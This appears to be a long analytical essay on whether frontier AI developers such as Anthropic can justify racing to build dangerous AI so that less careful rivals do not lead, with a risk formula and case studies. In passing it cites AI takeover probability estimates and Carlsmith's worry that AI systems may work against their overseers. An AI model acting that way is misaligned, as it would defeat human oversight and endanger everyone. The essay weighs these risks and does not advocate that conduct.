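# Arguments that a safety-focused AI developer must survive so that less careful ones do not lead: how to assess them

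## What the argument says and who has made it

Some developers of artificial intelligence use the survival argument to defend building a technology they themselves call dangerous. They say a careful developer should stay in business and stay competitive because less careful developers would otherwise gain power. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google in 2015. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, has since produced the fullest written record of the argument. People in American government and industry reason in much the same way about China.

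The argument concerns frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The danger it addresses is catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

Anthropic described that risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. It told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Risk factors fill nearly a third of the prospectus, more than double the space given to what the company does, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. The flotation in November still raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic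 says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list proves little about what a company believes. But Anthropic was writing about catastrophe in 2023, long before it had public shareholders to warn. Most people would expect a chemical company to stop making a product it thought had some chance of killing everyone, so Anthropic's decision to keep building AI needs explaining. One could say that Anthropic doesn't mean the warning, or that it means it and likes the money. Anthropic's own explanation is the survival argument.

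### The premises

Developers rarely write the whole argument down. Spelled out, it needs something like this:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not this developer does.
2. How carefully the leading developers work makes a real difference to catastrophe risk.
3. This developer is more careful than the ones that would take over its staff, customers, money and influence if it closed or fell behind.
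4. It can put its care to use only while it stays in business and close to the front.
5. The good it does there outweighs the harm its presence adds, including any pressure it puts on others to hurry.

These premises imply that the world is better off if the developer carries on. Whether that is enough to make carrying on permissible is a moral question that the premises don't settle.

The argument depends on what would have happened if the developer had closed, paused or refused. This makes it easier to satisfy than it first looks, since even a very dangerous developer can pass if the world would be worse without it. It is also harder to check, because nobody can observe the world without that developer.

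A developer's claim to be more careful usually relies on its safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. A framework is better evidence of what the company intends than of what it will do when the safeguards become expensive.

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster or spend less on safety because others may get ahead. They are a reason to fear what other developers would do, but also a harm that the careful developer may add to by competing. People who state the argument briefly tend to mention the rivals' hurry and leave out the careful developer's contribution to it.

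### Three claims that people run together

People use these premises to defend three claims of very different weight, often together: that the firm should exist, that it should stay at the frontier, and that it may take a particular risk because doing so keeps it in business or competitive.

The easiest claim to defend is that a safety-focused developer should exist, because a company can exist without being ahead of any competitor. It could study other companies' models, sell modest models of its own, publish safety research and lobby for regulation. Its defenders would have to show that it does more good this way than its people and money would do elsewhere, which is difficult but manageable.

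Defenders of staying at the frontier also have to explain why a model a year or two behind the best wouldn't be enough, and why whatever the newest models make possible is worth the effect that another rich competitor has on everyone's pace. Staying there is also expensive. The Straits Times puts Anthropic's spending commitments for the coming years at more than $500 billion, and the company will need sales on a similar scale to cover them.

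A risky act needs the most support. Suppose a company wants to release a model before it has finished testing it, because a rival released one last week. Even if the company should exist and be at the frontier, its managers would still have to show that they would lose their position by waiting a month, that no safer step would keep it, and that the position is worth the marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds to a stated baseline. Most lost sales don't threaten a company's survival. Risky acts also add up. A company that excuses enough of them on grounds of survival stops being the more careful developer, and then there is no reason to prefer its survival to anyone else's.

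So someone can think Anthropic should exist and still object to much of what it does. The thing to watch for in the statements that follow is treating "we need to be here" as if it justified "we need to do this."

### From OpenAI to xAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which he and Altman co-founded with others in December 2015. OpenAI's founding announcement made the case more tactfully, citing the need for a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

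In 2018 OpenAI went further and argued outright for staying at the frontier. It wrote in its charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most valuable work) changes society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building such a system first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

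All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, many of them in senior posts. Vox reported in 2023 that they said they had left to build a company that put safety first. Their main early statement of purpose, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), justifies building large models by the needs of safety research. It argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models and so can't be tested on small ones. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow, and if large models are very dangerous, proving it will require large models. A footnote adds that renting access to another company's model is not enough, because work on a model's internals and training requires developing the systems in-house.

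In the same text, Anthropic acknowledges that this approach has risks. It says it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but must also avoid being so cautious that safety-minded developers only ever study systems far behind the frontier. As an example of how it balanced the two, it says it trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022, kept it back for safety research, and began deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the publicly available state of the art had narrowed. This suggests that, at the time, a developer could be near the frontier without being first to market.

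*Core views* does not say that less careful companies would lead if Anthropic did not. Anthropic made that argument later, in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the character and values it wants its models to have and which it uses in training them. Anthropic admits there that it is in a "peculiar position", because it is building a technology it believes may be among the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to cede that ground to others who care less about safety.

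For this the company refers readers to *Core views*, which makes the research case. That case is easy to confuse with the one about careless rivals, but they fail in different circumstances. If governments forced every frontier developer to open its models fully to outside safety researchers, much of the research case for owning a frontier model would disappear, but the worry about careless rivals would remain. If the rivals all became as careful as Anthropic, that worry would disappear and the research case would remain. The "calculated bet" passage also begins with an "if" that it doesn't defend. It is only a two-sentence summary, but of the premises listed above, it leaves out only the one about net harm, because it doesn't address how Anthropic's own presence affects the race.

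*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 forum post from outside the labs, lists reasons that might make it sensible to build something so dangerous: a less safety-focused lab or China might otherwise get there first, several competing powerful systems might be worse than one, or researchers might need big models to make even bigger ones safe. The post calls on companies to tell the public which of these reasons they are acting on and which verifiable observations would make them consider stopping. A later reviewer of the post wrote that no lab had done so, and that *Core views* in particular did not count.

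Musk repeated the pattern with his next company, xAI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that summer he launched the company. He said at the time that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but since that did not seem realistic, he would try to build it well. His idea of building it well differed from Anthropic's. He wanted an AI that sought the truth above all, because he thought a system curious about the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. He accused OpenAI of training its models to be politically correct instead.

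Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI because they thought Google was the wrong company to lead. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI over safety, and Musk, who had also come to distrust OpenAI, started xAI. In each case the founders believed they would be more careful. They may have been right, but the field gained three more frontier developers.

### The version with countries in it

The argument also has a national version, in which China takes the place of the careless company. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses AI's dangers and calls for a battle plan against them.

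The national version of the argument often leaves out a claim it needs, that the country trying to lead is more careful than its rivals. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, stated a goal of American dominance, which is not a claim to be more careful. Also, if the point is that an American firm must lead, any American firm will do, so the prospect of China leading can't by itself explain why Anthropic has to be at the frontier when OpenAI and Google are already there.

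People sometimes attribute both versions to Amodei. Jasmine Sun of *The New York Times*, whom The Week quotes in *Anthropic* (2026), describes him as convinced that survival depends on his company building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before "less responsible" competitors such as OpenAI and the Chinese government. This is her reading of him, and it is a stronger claim than the "calculated bet" passage makes. Anthropic says there that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier, but not that one of them has to win.

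### Commercial success as part of the mission

By 2026 Anthropic was connecting the argument directly to its sales. It writes in the constitution that Claude is central to its commercial success, which is "central to our mission" because, it says, revenue pays for research on frontier models and helps the company influence policy and industry norms. *Wired* devoted an article to this reasoning in June and consulted Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's notice of the article is titled *Anthropic Thinks Its Own Success Is Key to Making AI Safe* (2026).

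This is hard to dispute as a description of how a company gets influence, but it has no natural stopping point. More revenue always pays for somewhat more research and brings somewhat more influence, so almost any profitable decision can be justified as serving the mission. However, Anthropic writes in the same document that it does not want helpfulness that creates serious risks for the world. As a public benefit corporation, it also has a legal duty, set out on the cover of its prospectus, to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI. Neither the statement nor the duty specifies how much success is enough.

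The analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety is itself harmful, because it gives the company licence to favour its business aggressively. A former employee similarly told *The Washington Post*, in a passage The Week also quotes, that many of the staff think it "responsible" for the firm to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. These two accounts don't establish what 5,300 people think, but they are what one would expect to hear if the argument for the company's existence had begun to serve as an argument for its growth.

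There are signs that the argument is also being used to defend particular risks. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind, its chief science officer Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes the remark from *Time*. Anthropic's prospectus may go further. Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of it, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Five months before the filing, the company had warned about the same development and urged a global pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*.

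A company that tells investors it may lose without some technology is reporting a commercial danger, as it is obliged to, and it would be unfair to treat that as a moral argument. But the argument starts from that danger. Once a company's survival depends on the step it considers most hazardous, anyone who thinks its survival is good for the world is under heavy pressure to approve the step. Some of Anthropic's old supporters seem to have lost patience. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a trillion-dollar public company that is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

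Critics also reject the argument's premise that the technology is bound to arrive. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic*, again in The Week's summary, sees a warped logic across the industry, whose most influential figures insist that nobody can stop AI while they spend fortunes to build it. He replies that no vision of the future is inevitable, however well funded. He has a point, because the people who say AI is coming regardless are among the main reasons it is coming. But the premise could still be true for any single developer, since its decision to stop might change very little unless the others stopped too.

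### Carlsmith's qualified defence

Joe Carlsmith's essay about his decision to join Anthropic is the most careful defence of working there, though he thinks that in a wiser world nobody would be allowed to do what Anthropic does. Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, and left in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He later wrote significant parts of Claude's constitution. He is therefore an interested party, as he acknowledges. He showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but he speaks only for himself.

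Carlsmith's assessment in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* starts from a bleak view of the risks. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing that outcome or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He also does not think any developer has an adequate plan. The best plan he knows of, which he had spent much of the previous year writing up, rests on the hope that either making superintelligence safe won't require rapid scientific advances, or AI systems short of superintelligence will make those advances for us. Those systems would have to work quickly, under commercial and geopolitical pressure, while humans struggle to check their work and some of the systems may be working against us.

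He concludes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify anyone trying to build it. The only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. He adds in a note that bad versions of this reasoning, such as wanting to be part of the action, are extremely easy to come by. He also says that governments and companies could in principle solve the problem by making sure that no one builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

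He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world because he judges that the good it does outweighs its marginal contribution to race dynamics, faster progress and risky deployment. The good consists of things that a frontier developer is unusually well placed to do and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do: share research on the most advanced models, publicly demonstrate alarming behaviour, improve industry norms, and support regulation and the right kind of pauses. He also feels worse about the present landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic.

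Carlsmith is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he gives good reasons for doubt. A fair version of the thought experiment must also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and the company has absorbed so much of the field's talent that this could change the answer. More importantly, he says in another footnote that he is wary of any story about Anthropic's good influence that relies on it doing the right thing at a significant, let alone crippling, cost to its commercial success. That applies to much of the list, because supporting a pause or disclosing that your own product is dangerous is expensive when it matters.

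Carlsmith's position supports the three claims very unevenly. It supports Anthropic's existence, with qualifications. It gives some support to Anthropic's being at the frontier, because the good he has in mind depends on having advanced models and the standing that comes with them. It gives almost no support to excusing a risky act as necessary for the company's survival. Carlsmith asks for extreme vigilance about the marginal risk that Anthropic's work creates, and he says explicitly that endorsing the company as a whole does not commit him to defending what it does.

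Carlsmith thinks nobody ought to be building superintelligence, but he denies that Anthropic should shut down alone today. One reader commented under the essay that it fully justified not working at Anthropic, though Carlsmith had concluded the opposite. The complaint is understandable, but the two positions are consistent, because a judgement about what the whole world should do does not settle what one company should do while the others carry on. Carlsmith defends his view even against decision theories on which the company should act as it wishes all the racers would.

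He does think a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial and institutional momentum. The essay doesn't say what conditions would make that the right decision, and another reader asked him what they would be.

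## Putting the argument as a comparison of risks

Carlsmith prefers a world with Anthropic in it to one without, but he doesn't quantify the difference. Writing the comparison as a formula shows which guesses about the future the conclusion depends on, though it doesn't make those guesses more accurate. The formula also limits how much danger a developer can excuse by pointing to its own importance.

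### Five inputs

The formula has five inputs, and "points" below always means percentage points.

- r_O is the catastrophe risk in a world without the firm, where only the other developers are at work.
- p is the chance that the firm's systems decide the outcome.
- r_S is the catastrophe risk if they do.
- b is the amount by which the firm lowers the risk from its rivals' systems, through its research, its example and its lobbying.
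- a is the risk that the firm's presence adds by speeding up the race.

Without the firm, the risk is simply r_O. With the firm, there is a chance p that its systems decide the outcome, at risk r_S, and a chance 1 − p that a rival's do, at risk r_O − b. Either way everyone has had less time to prepare, which adds a. The total risk with the firm is therefore p × r_S + (1 − p)(r_O − b) + a. Subtracting this from r_O gives D, the net reduction in risk that the world gets from having the firm:

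D = p(r_O − r_S) + (1 − p)b − a

The term p(r_O − r_S) is the firm's safety advantage multiplied by the chance that its own systems decide the outcome. The term (1 − p)b is the firm's good influence on its rivals, which counts only if a rival decides the outcome. The term a is the added risk from the extra competition. Anyone who uses the survival argument to defend the firm's existence is claiming at least that D is above zero.

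People often leave out p. In an online debate about Anthropic, one participant asked what followed if someone put the risk at 15% with Anthropic building artificial general intelligence and at 30% with another company building it. Another participant objected that for Anthropic to halve the risk, it would have to get there first, and its rivals would then have to refrain from building their own systems, which by default they would not. The questioner agreed, but said that the first company might still have a large say in how people used the technology and what rules grew up around it. The term p has to measure that influence, which is much less than a monopoly.

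Disputes about how dangerous AI is overall matter less here than one might expect, because D depends on r_O only through the difference between r_O and r_S. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers give odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for an AI catastrophe. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports that Amodei puts the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four. But these are odds for the actual world, which includes Anthropic, so in the formula they are estimates of r_O − D. Even someone who accepts Amodei's figure can't tell from it whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk.

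Estimates of how much care can change the risk are more useful, though they don't give r_O − r_S directly. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most careful of five plans and at 75% under the least careful, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. A careful company could not make that much difference just by leading, because the plans differ mainly in how much political will they require and how much time they leave for safety work. The 7% plan requires strong international cooperation and about ten years, and no company can supply those by being ahead of its competitors.

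### A worked example

In this example, r_O is 30% and r_S is 15%, as in the online debate. The firm has a 25% chance of deciding the outcome, lowers its rivals' risk by one percentage point, and adds two points of risk by speeding up the race. All five numbers are illustrative. The participant in the debate used the first two to pose a question, and the other three are invented.

D = 0.25 × (30 − 15) + 0.75 × 1 − 2 = 3.75 + 0.75 − 2 = 2.5 points

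The firm lowers catastrophe risk from 30% to 27.5%. That 2.5-point reduction would be an extraordinary achievement for a company, but it is only a sixth of the 15-point gap the debate started from.

If r_S rises to 25%, the firm is still five points safer than its rivals, but its net benefit is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 − 2 = 0. To do any good on balance, a firm has to be safer than its rivals by enough to make up for the competition it adds.

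The table gives the value at which each input would bring D to zero if the others stayed as they are in the example.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which D is zero |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of deciding the outcome | 25% | about 7% |
| r_S, risk if the firm's systems decide it | 15% | 25% |
| b, reduction in rivals' risk | 1 point | −2.3 points |
| a, risk added by speeding the race | 2 points | 4.5 points |

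The value for a is the most worrying because two well-informed people could easily differ by 2.5 points, the entire margin, on how much one company has sped up a whole industry.

The value of b can be negative because a firm's example can also make its rivals worse. As an example of positive influence, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the announcement of its revised safety framework, says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

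### The price of a single act

The formula also gives a test for a single risky act. The firm's survival lowers the risk of catastrophe from r_O by D, so an act that raises the firm's chance of survival lowers the risk by that increase multiplied by D. In the example, an act that raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points lowers the risk by 0.1 × 2.5, or 0.25 percentage points, which is one chance in 400. If the act itself adds more catastrophe risk than that, it fails the test, even if everything the firm believes about its own value is true.

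This is why a firm can't use its importance to the world to justify large risks. Suppose its managers think D is ten points, four times the figure in the example. By their estimate, the same act would reduce risk by one point. For the act to justify five points of added risk, D would have to be 50 points, which is impossible when r_O is only 30%, because the firm can't remove more risk than there is. Even if the firm were certain to decide the outcome and to do so safely, D would be 30 points, and a ten-point improvement in its chance of survival would reduce risk by three points.

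If releasing a model now instead of in a month raises the firm's chance of survival by only one percentage point, the early release is worth 0.025 percentage points, or one chance in 4,000.

A firm also can't reuse the same allowance for each risky act. At most, all its risky acts can turn certain failure into certain survival, which is worth D, so together they must add less than 2.5 points of catastrophe risk. If the firm would have had an 80% chance of surviving without any of them, the total allowance is half a point. A company that says on ten separate occasions that a shortcut raised its chance of survival by ten points is implying that it would certainly have failed without the shortcuts.

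Shortcuts can also reduce the benefit of the firm's survival. For example, a firm with a 90% chance of survival might be able to make its survival certain by cutting back its testing. If this raises r_S from 15% to 16%, D falls from 2.5 points to 2.25. Without the cut, the expected benefit is also 2.25 points (90% of 2.5), so cutting back testing brings the world no net benefit.

Managers often defend an act by saying it keeps the company competitive, which is a claim about p rather than survival. The formula supports this claim more strongly, since raising p from 25% to 35% adds 1.4 points to D if nothing else changes. But a developer usually gains ground by moving faster. If the extra speed adds one point to a and two points to r_S, D falls to 2.2 points. The firm is then more likely to decide the outcome, but the world is slightly worse off than before.

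D in this test has to cover only future effects. If the firm has already sped up the race and closing it wouldn't slow anyone down, those two points no longer count against its survival. The research it has published and the habits its rivals have copied would outlast it, so they have to be left out too. With both removed, the example gives 3.75 points, and the ten-point act is worth 0.375. Someone can therefore consistently believe that founding a company was a mistake and that letting it fail now would also be a mistake.

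The test also needs an estimate of the risk that the act adds, which usually only the company can make. Anthropic now publishes such estimates in its Risk Reports. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of the August edition's giving both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk, given that everyone else's models exist. This test needs the marginal figure, but that figure is also easier to understate. Williams and Freund point out that the company's old framework had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards, and that using it would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that the marginal increase was small even when it wasn't. Under the revised framework, whenever a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of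 the directors. The Trust can also ask for an outside review. It had not done so for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

A developer that cared only about preventing catastrophe would use something like this test privately. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* describes an imaginary company like this, which aims to minimise the risk of a takeover even when this requires dangerous actions. The plan is explicitly not meant to help a company justify its actions transparently. A company can use the same calculation to justify its actions publicly only if it shows its numbers and lets others dispute them.

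### What the formula leaves out

The most questionable assumption is that a single developer's systems decide the outcome. Perhaps any developer's systems could cause a catastrophe by themselves. If the other developers together carry a 30% risk and the careful firm adds an independent 15% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.7 × 0.85), or 40.5%. The careful firm has then raised the total risk by 10.5 percentage points. However careful it is, any risk of its own raises the total unless its influence on the others reduces their risk enough to offset it.

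Treating the risks as entirely separate is probably too pessimistic. Developers might all fail or all succeed at the same technical problem, and a safe, powerful system might help to contain a dangerous one. But the dispute matters more than most arguments over the exact values of r_O and r_S. Someone who expects one leading developer to shape everything that follows has much more reason to want a careful developer in the race than someone who expects half a dozen companies to run dangerous systems side by side.

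The formula also ignores how its inputs affect one another. A firm that falls behind may lose its influence on rivals along with its chance of deciding the outcome, so b may fall with p. A faster race may leave the firm less time to make its own systems safe, so r_S may rise with a. And if the firm helped persuade governments to slow everyone down, r_S and r_O would both fall, and the gap between them might shrink even as the world became much safer.

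The comparison leaves out harms short of catastrophe, so a firm could have a positive D and still do serious damage through cyberattacks or lost jobs. It also leaves out benefits other than preventing catastrophe, such as new medicines. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report counts some of these benefits, including especially beneficial uses of AI among the benefits of the company operating at the frontier.

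The formula also makes a monopoly look attractive. If p rises to 100% in the example, D rises from 2.5 points to 13, because no term depends on who ends up in charge or whether anyone can remove them. If a company or government used perfectly obedient AI to seize permanent power, that would not count as a loss of human control, since some humans would still be in control. Carlsmith worries that efforts to hold AI back could produce extreme concentrations of power, and he thinks that ideally no single government or multinational project would be able to impose such a risk on everyone either.

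Finally, D compares the firm only with its own absence. Suppose the same people could reduce catastrophe risk by three points by studying other companies' models and never training a frontier model themselves. Running the frontier firm would then be the wrong choice, even though its D of 2.5 points is positive. Each developer also takes the others as given when it works out its own D, so every company in a race could truthfully report a positive figure while all of them together made the world far more dangerous than if none of them were racing.

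### When nobody knows whether D is positive

Published estimates that put numbers on all five inputs are hard to find. Carlsmith says his doubts about Anthropic go beyond the usual uncertainty in AI work about whether an action helps or harms. He also doesn't think an employee's decision has to depend on whether the company helps or harms, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation. But he warns that by default people strengthen whatever their employer is already doing.

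Anthropic has made this comparison itself. The July 2026 version of its framework says that its Risk Reports will explain its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. The February report covers how the company's work may accelerate AI and the benefits of operating at the frontier, followed by an overall judgment of risk against benefit. These are close to the right questions, but Williams and Freund note that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that independent review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

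Informal guesses tend to cover only part of the formula. One commenter in an online discussion put the chance that Anthropic directly causes an existential catastrophe at 2–5%. This corresponds to p × r_S, which is 3.75% in the worked example. The guess is alarming, but it is consistent with either a positive or a negative D because it leaves out what would have happened without the company. The same commenter thought the risk from other developers was higher. Some of Anthropic's critics think, in effect, that a is larger than everything else combined. They argue that its founders sped up AI so much, first by scaling up language models at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor, that nothing they did afterwards could make up for it.

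Such disagreements can easily change the sign. Here are three illustrative sets of inputs, none of them outlandish.

| | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| r_O − r_S | 5 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| b | 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| a | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| D | −2.8 points | 2.5 points | 7.3 points |

According to this table, D is between about −3 and +7, and its value depends mostly on how much safer the firm is and how much it speeds up the race. Reporting only the middle column or only an average would be misleading. Suppose an assessor gives the unfavourable column a 60% chance of being right and the other two 20% each. The average is then about +0.3 points, so the assessor could report that the firm is beneficial in expectation while believing that it is probably making things worse. Some people would still act on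 the average, and there is a case for that when the stakes are this high. But they should also report the chance that D is negative and how much of the average depends on the favourable guess.

Who makes the estimate also matters. If a hundred people estimate D and only the most optimistic of them start companies, the founders will tend to have overestimated it, even if none of them is dishonest or greedy. An estimate from someone with no company to defend avoids this problem, although an outsider will know less about r_S.

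Given the range in the table, an act that raises the firm's chance of survival by ten points is worth between −0.28 and +0.73 points. At the lower end, helping the firm survive is harmful, so the act fails the test even if it adds no risk of its own. A manager who wants to justify a particular danger by the firm's survival therefore has to defend a positive value of D, then show that the danger is smaller than D multiplied by the increase in the firm's chance of survival.

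## Finding out who would take the firm's place

Managers who say the world would be more dangerous without their firm need to know who would replace it, how much of its work they would take over, and how soon. Saying "someone worse would lead" leaves these questions unanswered. The formula's figure for risk without the firm can't be any better than the answers.

### Following what the firm has

The practical way to build the counterfactual is to list what the firm has and ask where each thing would go.

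If the firm closes, its staff can join a rival, start a company, move to a university, non-profit or government, or retire. The cloud company that owns the chips the firm uses will rent them to another customer, so a closure mainly affects orders for chips not yet built. Customers can switch quickly if they designed their software to work with several models. Investors can't recover what the firm has spent, but they can give a rival the money they had set aside for the next funding round, or leave AI if the closure frightens them. Political influence is the hardest to trace. A rival may take the firm's place at meetings, but it can't inherit the credibility the firm earned by warning people about its own product.

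A developer that closes also leaves behind its trained models. If it went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell them, and the buyer would get a frontier model without the years of work it took to build. To prevent such a sale, a safety-minded firm that meant to close would have to arrange beforehand to delete its models or leave them with someone it trusted.

Who takes the firm's place depends largely on how it leaves. If it closes, all its researchers, customers and other resources become available to rivals at once. If it falls behind, it probably loses its most sought-after researchers and biggest customers first. If it refuses a contract, it should lose only that contract, unless the customer retaliates.

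When a firm exits, other developers may do all of its work just as fast, none of it, or, as is usual, part of it. Suppose a firm does a fifth of all frontier development and its rivals would pick up 70% of that within a year. Its closure then removes 6% of the world's frontier work and shifts another 14% to other developers. An assessor still has to find out which developers those are.

The survival argument works only if other developers would take over most of the firm's work. If nobody did, closing the firm would slow AI down, which people who fear a catastrophe should mostly welcome. But the firm usually also says that its safety research would be hard to replace. Both claims can be true, because customers pay for models and hardly anyone pays for published safety research. Still, the firm has to argue for this difference, since its safety researchers could continue their work elsewhere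 if it closed.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the owner of the computers it ran on, offered to hire him and anyone who came with him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned.

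When OpenAI's executives told the board that the company might not survive, Helen Toner of CSET, then a director, replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission, according to *The New York Times*. Her reply was logically right, though people have often repeated it as proof of fanaticism. OpenAI's stated mission was that artificial general intelligence should benefit humanity, and a charity set up to pursue that mission can't assume that its own subsidiary will always further it. OpenAI had already implied this in its charter, where it promised to stop competing with a careful enough rival.

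Whether she was right about OpenAI in particular depended on how much of its work another firm would have taken over, which in this case would have been an unusually large share. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that week that if OpenAI disappeared, his company had the people, computing capacity, data and legal rights to carry on. By destroying OpenAI, the board would have left its work to a much larger company that no charity controlled.

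Anthropic, as well as Microsoft, stood to gain. *The Information* reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Reuters reported that the board had asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and consider merging the two companies, and that he declined both. If he had agreed and enough staff had stayed, the replacement would have been a developer that presented itself as the more careful one.

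The board gave in after five days and Altman returned. Nobody had moved, so the letter is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. The signatories were bargaining for their old jobs under their old boss, and many were about to sell shares at a high price. Some would surely have gone elsewhere once the company was gone. The people who did leave over the next year or so went to different places. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, went to Anthropic, while Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati each founded another AI company. Staff who threaten to leave together may all go to one rival, but people who leave one at a time spread out, and some of them start new competitors.

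### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) is better evidence because a developer actually refused something and others took the work.

Anthropic had a strong position with the government to lose. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

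In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction on the military's use of Claude and to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the military already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic could not directly see how the Department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

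Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and told him that the Department had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or might use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in early March.

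#### Who took the work, and on what terms

OpenAI reached a classified agreement on 27 February, one day after Amodei's refusal. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed terms earlier that month, as Democratic senator Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract. The contract lets the Department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had rejected. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. This limit is weak by itself because, as Warren points out, no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and the Department writes its own policy.

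OpenAI gives other reasons for confidence. It runs the models only in the cloud, behind safety systems it controls and with its own security-cleared staff involved, and it says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself. It also says the contract holds the Department to today's laws and policies even if they change later. On 2 March it announced an added clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. OpenAI claims these safeguards give more protection than Anthropic's contract did. It says it asked the Department to offer every developer the same terms and told the government it opposed the designation.

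The first replacement claimed to hold the same two limits. Outsiders would need to see the whole contract to tell whether it found a better way to enforce them or accepted the wording Anthropic refused and described the result too favorably.

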